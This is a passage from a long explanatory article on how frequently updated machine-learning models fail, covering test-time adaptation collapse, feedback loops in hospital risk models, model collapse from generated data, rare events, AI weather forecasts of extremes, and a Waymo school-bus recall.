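ETA lowers entropy only on images that already have fairly low entropy and differ from earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty for moving far from the original settings. CoTTA restores a random 0.1 percent of the model's settings at every step to prevent collapse, but it still collapsed. In the main tests, EATA was the only recent method that stayed above the unadapted model at every level. With a vision transformer, a different type of network, EATA also collapsed, scoring 38.5 percent on the medium level, compared with 42.0 percent without adaptation and 50.2 percent for RDumb.

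Resetting works because a model adapts faster than it collapses. In a separate test, ETA's accuracy on a new kind of damage peaked after about 12,500 images, then fell more slowly than it had risen. A reset therefore causes a short period of poor predictions but removes all the accumulated errors. Resetting does not always beat leaving the model unadapted, however. On the hard level, one of the nine networks that Press and colleagues tried scored 8.0 percent with RDumb and 9.3 percent without adaptation.

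### Better resets and frozen teachers

A fixed schedule can reset a model that is working well or fail to reset one that is collapsing. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) instead reset the model when its answers become more concentrated than their running average, because the main symptom of collapse is giving the same few answers to everything. Their method restores the layers nearest the output first, where the damage from wrong labels tends to begin, and keeps much of what the other layers have learned.

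With one strong adaptation method, ROID, this raised accuracy on the hard level from 15.4 percent under fixed resets to 22.2 percent. On the easy and medium levels, the gains were 1.7 and 2.8 points. When each kind of damage lasted for an unpredictable time, fixed resets lowered ROID's accuracy on the hard level from 16.5 to 16.0 percent, while the new method raised it to 21.6 percent. Unnecessary resets did little harm. Lim and colleagues found that a more sensitive trigger improved accuracy even when it caused more false alarms.

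Collapse remains a problem for newer methods. In the same study, REM, published in 2025, scored 66.2 percent on the easy level with a vision transformer, the best of any method, so a team that tested only on easy images would have chosen it. On the hard level it scored 11.0 percent, compared with 14.8 percent for the unadapted model.

Many methods use two copies of the same model, a *teacher* that supplies the pseudo-labels and a *student* that learns from them. After each step, the teacher's parameters typically become 99.9 percent of their old values plus 0.1 percent of the student's. This averaging should keep the teacher stable, but the original model's share in the teacher shrinks to 37 percent after 1,000 steps and to less than 1 percent after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including their errors.

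Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, compared a teacher that is updated from its student with one that never changes. On one pass through a standard set of damaged photographs, a simple student scored 27.3 percent with the changing teacher and 28.8 percent with the frozen one. After 20 passes, the averages were 7.9 and 31.3 percent, compared with 18.0 percent for the model without adaptation. The frozen teacher still makes mistakes, but they don't grow as they do when the teacher and student learn from each other.

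The pattern held across four published methods, five benchmarks and two batch sizes. Accuracy fell at least 1 point below the unadapted model's in 21 of the 40 combinations with moving teachers, compared with three of the 40 with frozen teachers.

Freezing the teacher limits how much the student can learn. CoTTA did badly on many of the long tests but very well on the repeated photographs with large batches, where it reached 52.8 percent accuracy. Freezing its teacher reduced that to 35.4 percent. Sójka and colleagues suspect that CoTTA would eventually collapse there too, because it got a growing number of images wrong that the original model had got right.

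The successful remedies in this field, like ADAPT and LFreeDA, all keep something that the model's own errors cannot alter, such as the original settings or the original true labels. This safeguard can leave a model out of date when conditions change permanently. For example, a fraud model that resets to its original state every week goes back to detecting last year's patterns of fraud, and only new labels can correct that.

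### Detecting a collapse without labels

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the label-free detector of Amoukou and colleagues to models that keep changing. A monitor with a fixed confidence threshold would fail here, because entropy minimisation raises confidence whether or not the answers are right. The paper's monitor therefore keeps 1,000 labelled examples from before deployment. After every update, it uses them to find the level of uncertainty that best separates the current model's right answers from its wrong ones. It then counts how many new inputs exceed that level and uses the count to compute a cautious, low estimate of the error rate. In the paper's tests, the monitor is set to limit the chance of a false alarm to 20 percent over the whole run.

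To test the monitor on a collapse, Schirmer and colleagues caused one by running Tent with far too large a step size on slightly noisy photographs. Within a few steps the model gave every image the same label, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. With a suitable step size, the model did not collapse and the monitor raised no alarm. In other tests, severe noise from the start set off the alarm within 25 batches.

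This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers only one collapse, a sudden one at the very start. Like the detector it extends, the monitor tracks the average since deployment, so it would take much longer to detect a late collapse. Restarting the average now and then would shorten the delay, but each restart would add a new risk of a false alarm.

The monitor also missed severe damage when the adaptation method changed only the model's last layer. Replacing the uncertainty measure with one based on an input's distance from the typical member of each class improved the results. The guarantee on false alarms depends on an assumption much like the original detector's. That assumption held in nearly all the tests, but Schirmer and colleagues note that checking it requires labels from the new data, which a team using test-time adaptation does not have.

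### Deliberate contamination

The faults described so far were accidents, but anyone who can put bad data into the update loop can cause similar harm on purpose. Retraining nightly rather than yearly gives that person 365 opportunities a year instead of one. If nobody reviews the data or the labels, nobody can catch the contamination before the next model trains on it.

Alam and colleagues warn that deliberate contamination could make pseudo-labelling reinforce wrong predictions. Some training methods tolerate random labelling errors fairly well, but defending against errors that an attacker has chosen for their effect remains an open problem. Once a team discovers the contamination, a fast update loop lets it replace the model within a day, provided it still has data or an earlier version that it knows to be clean.

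## When using a model changes the data it is retrained on

A model can degrade its own training data even if every record is accurate. People act on its predictions, their actions change the outcomes, and the next model learns from the changed outcomes.

Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients with similar symptoms as likely to deteriorate, and 50 of them would deteriorate under ordinary care. Staff treat all 100 early and prevent 40 of those cases, so only 10 patients deteriorate. The hospital then retrains the model on its records, which show 100 patients with these symptoms and 10 deteriorations. The retrained model gives such patients a risk score of 10 percent. If staff give early treatment only to patients who score above 30 percent, the next 100 get ordinary care and 50 deteriorate. The next retraining raises the score back to 50 percent, so staff resume early treatment and the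 cycle repeats.

Every label in this example is correct, but the old records measured the risk without early treatment, whereas the new ones measure the risk with it. Staff need to know the risk without early treatment when they decide whom to treat. Retraining weekly instead of yearly would only make the score swing back and forth faster.

Monitoring can make matters worse. The first model predicted 50 deteriorations and the hospital recorded 10, so the model looks badly wrong when it is doing the most good. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this with a published hospital model in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. As they made treatment more frequent and effective, the model's measured AUROC dropped sharply, although its true predictive ability had not changed. They warn that a hospital might respond by updating or abandoning a model that works.

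### What happened in simulated intensive care

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment, so researchers have studied the loop mainly by simulation. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated it using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. Their 2022 preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, gives more detail.

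For the retraining test, the researchers split the records into ten periods of equal length and trained a model on one period to predict deaths. They then simulated its use in the next period by changing some recorded deaths to survivals, as if staff had acted on a correct warning and saved the patient. The share of correct warnings that saved someone ranged from 5 to 75 percent. They retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

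Every model had to catch 90 percent of deaths and was judged by its *specificity*, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. One retraining cut specificity by 9 to 39 percent of its previous value. In a Boston test where only 5 percent of correct warnings saved a patient, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. The losses levelled off after two or three retrainings. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the example above.

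Successful treatment probably does not account for the whole 39 percent. Those runs also assumed that staff neglected 1 percent of the patients the model had correctly cleared, and that these patients died. If 100 of 1,000 patients would otherwise die, saving 5 percent of those the model correctly flags changes four or five records, and the neglect changes about four more. Deaths among patients who looked safe are hard to predict, so a model that must catch 90 percent of all deaths will raise many more false alarms. However, Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impaired the models even without neglect.

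Using one model can also spoil the data used to train another. In the second scenario, staff used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, and preventing some of those injuries also prevented some deaths. A mortality model trained afterwards on the same hospital's records lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity, although nobody had used it. In the third scenario, staff used both models at once, and acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition, which made the other model's prediction out of date. At the highest rate of intervention, this invalidated about 25 percent of the kidney predictions and 30 percent of the mortality predictions.

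Vaid and colleagues found no updating strategy that worked in every setting. They don't recommend leaving models unchanged either, because patients and medical practice change.

### Predictions that come true because people believe them

A model's predictions can also help cause the outcomes they predict. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that helps decide who gets ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. The model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9 percent chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only above 10 percent, so the patient does not get it and dies. After more such deaths, the retrained model puts the chance of survival at zero. Monitoring would not detect a problem, because the predictions match the outcomes.

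Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a similar loop with about 31,000 intensive-care stays in Boston. When the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, they changed the record to a death, as if doctors had switched to palliative care. A model updated every year did much better than one trained on data from 1996–97 and never updated, but it did worse once this feedback was added.

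In one test, AUROC remained stable through 50 updates while the share of survivors wrongly flagged as likely to die kept rising. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. The survivors mislabelled as deaths hardly changed that ranking, but they shifted the cut-off between "will die" and "will survive".

Small updates on only the newest batch of data made false alarms rise fastest. Refitting on the past year alone was also among the worst policies, although an earlier study of the same hospital, which did not include feedback, had found that it worked best. Adam and colleagues got the smallest rise by keeping all the data, including the original training set.

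They call their simulation a worst case, and it is extreme. About 10 percent of the patients died, and the model initially flagged about 20 percent of survivors. If doctors trusted the model completely, deaths would rise from 10 to 28 per 100 patients, which a hospital would surely notice. False alarms generally grew more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement.

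### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that influence what they predict. Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of the data that appear once people act on that model. Each retraining chooses the settings with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

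θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θₜ).

A model is at a *stable point* if retraining it on the data it produces gives back the same model.

The hospital example with the 30 percent cut-off has no stable point. A score above the cut-off leads to a risk of 10 percent and a score below it to a risk of 50 percent, so the score never matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

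The score can stabilize if staff respond to it more gradually. Suppose the percentage of patients they treat is twice the score, so they treat everyone at a score of 50 percent and 20 in 100 patients at a score of 10 percent. Successive retrainings then give scores of 50, 10, 42, 16 and 37 percent, and the swings shrink until the score settles near 28 percent. Of every 100 patients, staff then treat 56, which prevents 22 cases, and 28 patients deteriorate, as predicted.

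If staff instead treat three patients for each percentage point of the score, up to all 100 patients, the score eventually alternates between 10 and 38 percent. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that a loop like this settles into alternating between two values if the outcome responds too strongly to the score.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

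ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data move when the model's settings change by a given amount. γ is the smallest curvature of the loss, or how sharply it rises on either side of its minimum. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the settings or the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the hospital example with squared error, β and γ are both 2, so ε must be below 1 to guarantee that the distance shrinks. ε is 0.8 when staff treat twice the score and 1.2 when they treat three times the score. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the theorem's conditions fails.

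The condition does not depend on how often the model is retrained. Retraining more often therefore brings a converging loop to its stable point sooner, provided that outcomes arrive quickly enough, but it speeds up the swings in a loop that doesn't converge.

### Stable does not mean best

At a stable point, a model correctly predicts the outcomes that result from its use, but those outcomes may be bad. The table compares three scores for the same 100 patients when the share of patients that staff treat is twice the score. The error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a deterioration counts as 1 and a recovery as 0.

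| Score | Patients treated | Patients who deteriorate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% (stable point) | 56 | 28 | 0.20 |
| 35% (lowest error) | 69 | 22 | 0.19 |
| 50% (fewest deteriorations) | 100 | 10 | 0.25 |

If treatment is harmless and the hospital can provide it to everyone, the score that is best for the patients has the largest error of the three. With few beds or serious side effects, treating fewer people might be better, but there would still be no particular reason for the stable point to be the right number.

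Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under similar conditions, stable models lie close to those with the lowest error if the data respond only weakly to the model. That result concerns prediction error, not patients' health. According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a model can keep its accuracy after deployment and still cause harm, and a drop in its ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may mean that it is helping.

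Including older data in retraining can stop the swings. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges in more cases than using the latest round alone. In the example that alternates between 10 and 38 percent, pooling the records from every round, including those from before the first model, brings the score to about 23 percent. But the result is still only a stable point, and old records become misleading if the disease or the patients change for reasons unrelated to the model.

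### Model collapse

Generative models, which produce text or images, can degrade when developers train them on the output of earlier models. Researchers call this *model collapse*, and Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in 2024. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes it as a gradual loss of information about the real data. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), an editorial published alongside the study by Vaid and colleagues compared model collapse with the problem in that study. The hospital's records are at least true, whereas generated data can contain the earlier model's errors.

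A simple example shows why uncommon cases tend to disappear first. Suppose each generation fits a bell curve to 100 numbers drawn from the previous generation's curve. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is 1 percent too low on average, so after 100 generations the average variance falls to 37 percent of the original. With a curve that narrow, values within one original standard deviation of the centre rise from 68 to 90 percent of the output, while values more than three original standard deviations out fall from about one in 370 to about one in a million. Someone reading typical outputs might notice little change.

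*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that the variance in this kind of loop eventually falls to zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimates speed up the collapse. The loss of variance depends on the number of generations, not on elapsed time, so a developer who replaced all the training data with generated data monthly would lose the variance 12 times as fast as one who did so yearly.

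### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

Developers can keep the real data when they retrain a model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when generated data accumulated alongside the original data instead of replacing them. Other researchers dispute how much this helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites one study in which collapse persisted even when real and generated data were mixed, and another arguing that accumulation only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* adds that a model trained on the accumulated mixture can do worse than one trained on the real data alone.

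Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* uses the word for errors that grow without limit. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses it for any decline in performance as developers use more generated data, and says that even a small proportion of generated data can cause a decline.

Both sides can be right about the same system. Suppose a model only estimates an average, and its first estimate, from real data, has an error variance of 1. Each generation then produces a new batch of data, of the same size and spread, around its own estimate. If each batch replaces the last, the error variance is 2 in the second generation, 3 in the third and 100 in the hundredth. If each batch is added to the earlier data, the error variance is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. The error variance stays bounded, so the model does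 not collapse in the first sense, but it is up to 64 percent larger than with the real data alone.

Adding fresh real data in every round works better than keeping only the original set. In the example, adding an equal batch of new real data each time would shrink the error towards zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* reports that regularly adding real data prevents collapse, and the 2026 review cites a proof that stability requires a high enough share of real data.

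### Recording what staff did

Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record which predictions staff acted on. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid says this should be done "promptly" and that the findings also apply outside health care.

These records are necessary for most corrections, but they don't supply the missing outcomes. Vaid and colleagues tried two methods, and neither fully restored performance. When they gave the model an extra column showing whether staff had acted, it relied on that column too much and did worse on later patients. They also tried removing the treated patients from the training data, but this removes many of the sickest people, and in the hospital example it would remove all 100.

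Ansari and colleagues correct the measured accuracy using an estimate of the treatment's effect. Suppose the 100 flagged patients are among 1,000 in the hospital, that 10 percent of the warnings are recorded as correct, and that a trial has shown the extra treatment prevents 40 cases, or 4 percent of all patients. Dividing that 4 percent by the 10 percent of patients flagged gives 40 percentage points. Adding these to the recorded 10 percent recovers the true figure of 50 percent.

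The correction worked well in their simulations, but it is only as good as the estimate of the treatment's effect. Without a trial, that estimate depends on the assumption that researchers have measured everything that affects both who gets treated and who recovers. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

Another option is to build a model that predicts what would happen with or without a given treatment, such as early antibiotics. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach where good data exist, ideally from randomised trials. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) notes that fixing a treatment's effect at its true causal value makes ordinary predictions less accurate. It therefore proposes using one model for the first prediction and another for later changes in treatment.

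### Keeping a comparison group

The most direct remedy is a *holdout set*, a random group of patients for whom the hospital does not compute a score. Doctors still treat them as they would have without the model. The hospital then retrains the model on this group only, so its predictions cannot have influenced the outcomes. Patients whom doctors chose not to treat are not a substitute, because the doctors had reasons for their choice.

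Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, show how to choose the size of the group. If it has *n* of *N* patients, the total harm is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here k₁ is the average harm to a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average harm to a patient with a score trained on *n* held-out patients. Suppose that 10 percent of 10,000 patients would suffer a complication without the score, and that the score reduces this to 6 + 400/*n* percent. Total complications are then lowest when 1,000 patients are held out. Those patients suffer 100 complications and the other 9,000 suffer 576, for a total of 676, compared with 1,000 if nobody had a score. But the held-out patients suffer 36 more complications than they would have with the score.

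Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding the model's score from some patients (a holdout set) can be more ethical than scoring everyone, because without a holdout set a biased score harms the other patients. They accept that a holdout set is unsuitable where leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable, and say it is easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay. Ansari and colleagues add that withholding the score becomes harder to justify once it is part of standard care. A hospital could instead randomise whole wards, but Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

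A bank has the same problem if its fraud model blocks payments. The cardholder has no charge to dispute, so a careless system could record every blocked fraud as legitimate. The bank can keep a comparison group at much lower cost by letting through a few suspicious payments chosen at random. For example, a bank might flag 100 payments a day, each for $50 and half of them fraudulent. If it lets 10 through, it loses about $250 a day in refunds and learns what would have happened to payments like the ones it blocked.

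## Why frequent retraining does not teach rare and unseen events

The bank's comparison group can show true outcomes only for the kinds of payment it includes. A group of ten payments a day will hardly ever include a kind of fraud that occurs once in 100,000 payments. Retraining more often doesn't help, because the number of examples depends on how many payments the bank has handled.

If an event has probability *p* in each case and the cases are independent, a window of W cases contains at least one example with probability

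1 − (1 − p)^W.

Suppose a small card issuer handles 1,000 payments a day and trains its model on the latest 10,000. If a type of fraud occurs on average once in 100,000 payments, the chance that the training window contains at least one example is about 9.5 percent, and the chance that it contains two or more is only 0.5 percent. If the issuer retrains every night, the new model will have seen no example of this fraud on about nine nights out of ten. Hourly retraining would produce 24 times as many models, but about nine in ten would still be trained without an example.

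| Window (payments) | Time to collect | Average number of examples | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 days | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 100 days | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 300 days | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 years | 10 | 99.995% |

A window of nearly three years would bring back the drift error described earlier, because most of its ordinary payments would be out of date. The issuer can avoid this by dropping old ordinary payments and keeping every old example of a rare fraud. That works if the fraud looks the same when it returns, but it can't prepare the model for the fraud's first occurrence.

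Fast retraining does help when rare events come in bursts. If these frauds arrive 20 at a time, a burst occurs about once every five and a half years, so the model will almost certainly have no recent example when one begins. An issuer that gets its labels within hours could still learn from the first few frauds and block the rest, but with a 30-day delay, the burst would probably be over before the labels arrived.

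### What an empty record can rule out

A type of fraud can occur even if an issuer has never recorded it. By the statistical *rule of three*, if *n* independent cases contain no example of an event, its probability is at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, since any higher probability would leave the record empty less than 5 percent of the time. An issuer with 10,000 payments and no example can therefore rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true rate in this case.

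The rule of three covers a single event that somebody has thought of. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, covers every kind of event that is missing from the record. It puts the probability that the next case will be of a new kind at

N₁/N,

where N is the number of recorded cases and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once.

Suppose investigators sort 1,000 confirmed frauds by method and find 60 methods with only one fraud each. If they took each fraud out of the file in turn and compared it with the other 999, exactly 60 would use a method not found among the rest. The next fraud to arrive is in much the same position, so the estimated chance that its method is new is 6 percent.

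Neither formula contains the number of retrainings. Both assume the mix of cases stays the same, so if criminals are inventing new methods, the true share of new ones will be higher than 6 percent.

### Surprises that keep coming after each fix

Philip Koopman (2018), an engineer who works on the safety of driverless cars, imagined a team that fixes every problem it finds. Its cars drive 1 billion test miles and meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles, or about 1,000 times.

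If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, each occurs once in 100 million miles. The cars meet each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs once in 100 billion miles, and the cars meet only 1 percent of them. After the engineers have fixed all of those, the cars still meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles, compared with every 1 million before.

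Faster updates make little difference in the case with 100,000 kinds of surprise. A fleet that drives 1 million miles a day would need 1,000 days to complete the test. Even if the engineers fixed each surprise and updated every car overnight, by the end they would have released about 1,000 successful fixes and made the cars 1 percent safer.

The Good–Turing estimate can help a team find out whether its surprises come from a few kinds or many. It estimates the probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind as the share of logged surprises that are the only one of their kind. With 100 kinds, a log of 1,000 surprises would contain hardly any of these. With 100,000 kinds, it would contain about 990, so the next surprise would have about a 99 percent chance of being new.

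Engineers call such a distribution *heavy-tailed*, meaning that many kinds of event are each very unlikely but together make up a large share of the total. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* points out that each kind is probably missing from the training data. The forum essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* adds that the problems differ, so patching one doesn't fix the others.

That last claim matters most because Koopman's arithmetic assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Suppose instead that the 100,000 kinds form 1,000 families of 100, and that a fix for one member works for the whole family. The same billion miles would then reveal about 63 percent of the families, and fixing them would raise the distance between surprises to 2.7 million miles. With only 100 families, the engineers would fix nearly everything. How much a model gains from a rare event therefore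 depends on how well what it learns applies to similar events.

### An AI weather model without strong storms

Researchers can test how far such lessons carry by removing a kind of event from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an AI model that learns to forecast from past weather without using physical equations. They took a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015 and made five training sets from it:

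- the full record
- the record without tropical storms of roughly Category 3 to 5, which removed a quarter of the data
- a control set that was just as small but kept all the strong storms
- the record without strong storms in the western Pacific
- the record without strong storms in the North Atlantic

They trained five models on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Lower air pressure at a storm's centre means a stronger storm, and in all 20 it fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa).

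Models trained on the full or control data forecast these storms fairly well, although they tended to make them too weak. Forecasts from models trained without strong storms barely went below 980 hPa. When started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. Almost every forecast of Hurricane Lee from the full and control models reached Category 5, whereas every forecast from the models trained without strong storms stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

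Nothing in those forecasts indicated that they were wrong. The models trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on everyday weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms, so an average score would not have exposed the gap.

The reduced training data still included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help the models predict strong tropical storms, because they work by a different physical mechanism. Strong tropical storms in another ocean did help. Models trained without strong western Pacific storms predicted that all the test storms there would strengthen, and on three of the 13 they did about as well as models trained on the full data. Models trained without strong North Atlantic storms also did much better than those trained without any strong tropical storms.

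Sun and colleagues tested one fairly old model on one kind of event, and their expectation that other AI weather models would behave similarly is a guess. Their experiment also doesn't show that a model can learn from a single example, since moments with a storm below 970 hPa made up about 5 percent of the full data. But it separates the effect of which examples a model has seen from the effect of how recently it was trained. Adding strong storms to the training data closed most of the gap, while retraining the reduced model daily on calm weather would have left it in place.

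### Record-breaking weather

Larger comparisons of AI and physics-based forecasts have reached opposite conclusions. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any measured at that place in that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 alone, this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

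The AI models mostly did better than HRES across all weather, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit.

Scoring only the cases in which a record occurred can favour a forecaster who predicts records too often, since someone who forecast record heat every day would score very well. Zhang and colleagues therefore also scored the cases in which a model predicted a record, and HRES still performed better.

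Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found that AI models miss more records than HRES but raise fewer false alarms. Measures that count both kinds of error generally reversed the ranking and favoured the AI models. One of those measures penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. This favours models that rarely forecast records, and might not suit somebody deciding whether to evacuate a town.

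The difference came mainly from systematic bias, which forecasters can partly correct, rather than from a lack of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) corrected every model's forecasts before scoring them. Two of the three AI models then gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, even at record-breaking levels.

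*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result for AI. It tests two newer AI systems that each produce an *ensemble*, a set of 50 or more possible forecasts from which a meteorologist can calculate probabilities. The table compares them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat records over land in 2022. The Brier score, used earlier for the hospital's risk scores, is the average squared error of the forecast probabilities.

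| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast | Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | baseline |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | 9–17% | 24% |

The AI probabilities were also well calibrated, so they indicated when a record was likely. Zhang and his co-author Sebastian Engelke had told Physics World (2026) that they suspected such ensembles would share the older models' limits. Wessel's results are evidence against this for heat records.

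Those results cover one year and one variable, and they depend on which weather data count as correct, which can be uncertain for rare events. One standard reconstruction contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and another 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI models lost most of their lead when measured against the first reconstruction, and the physics-based ensemble won on some scores, but the AI models were ahead again when measured against 5,778 weather stations.

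Wessel and colleagues say their findings don't rule out limits on extrapolation, and the findings are compatible with the cyclone experiment. A temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in many other places, so global training data contains plenty of examples. A warm January night can also count as a heat record. The cyclone experiment, by contrast, removed strong tropical storms worldwide from the training data.

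Results for real cyclones show the same division. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025, but tended to underestimate the storms' strongest winds. Sun and colleagues point out that a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. AI can lose its advantage when the path itself is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an AI model, beat physics-based models on typhoon paths overall but did worse on the rare typhoons that turn suddenly.

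### Striped trucks in Ukraine

An opponent can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. In 2026, Russian forces began painting zebra stripes on military vehicles behind the front in Ukraine, apparently to confuse the image-recognition software on Ukrainian attack drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that striped vehicles no longer look like the images in the software's training data. He said that the developers would have to retrain it on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and that the Russians could then change the pattern. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a post from his laboratory, RNL, makes the same argument. By the time RFE/RL reported this, a truck with a swirling black-and-white design had already appeared.

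The time needed to collect those pictures has the same effect as the bank's label delay. Nightly retraining can't shorten it, and if the Russians keep repainting before enough pictures are collected, the software will always be out of date. Repainting one truck is cheap, but repainting a whole army's trucks every few weeks would be a lot of work, so collecting pictures faster would at least make the trick harder to keep up.

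Nobody has published figures on how much the stripes reduce the drones' success, so the only evidence for the effect is expert opinion. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was "continuously adapting too" but gave no details. He said a human authorises every strike. Humphreys thinks people can easily see through the disguise, so an operator watching the video may spot a truck that the software missed.

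The developers could prepare for new patterns by training on pictures of trucks in thousands of artificial colour schemes, so that the software relies more on shape. In a weapon, this has a drawback, because paint is one of the features that distinguish military buses from school buses. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy notes that software trained on military buses should not extend its detections to school buses.

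### Waymo's school-bus violations

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. Stopped school buses are uncommon in a day's driving, but they are foreseeable.

A software release in August 2025 caused the problem, according to Waymo's account to the US road-safety regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off.

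Waymo then updated its cars quite quickly. Its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, engineers found the cause in October, and every affected car had a fix by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. Waymo reported no collisions.

The violations continued. In a letter published by NHTSA, the Austin school district in Texas counted 19 since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, although some cars were still waiting for the fix then. The violations after the rollout had finished are more telling. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another on 25 March 2026.

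At least one of these had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the January case. The car stopped and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. An update to the driving software could not have corrected this false label, though it might have made the car check the answer against its own cameras.

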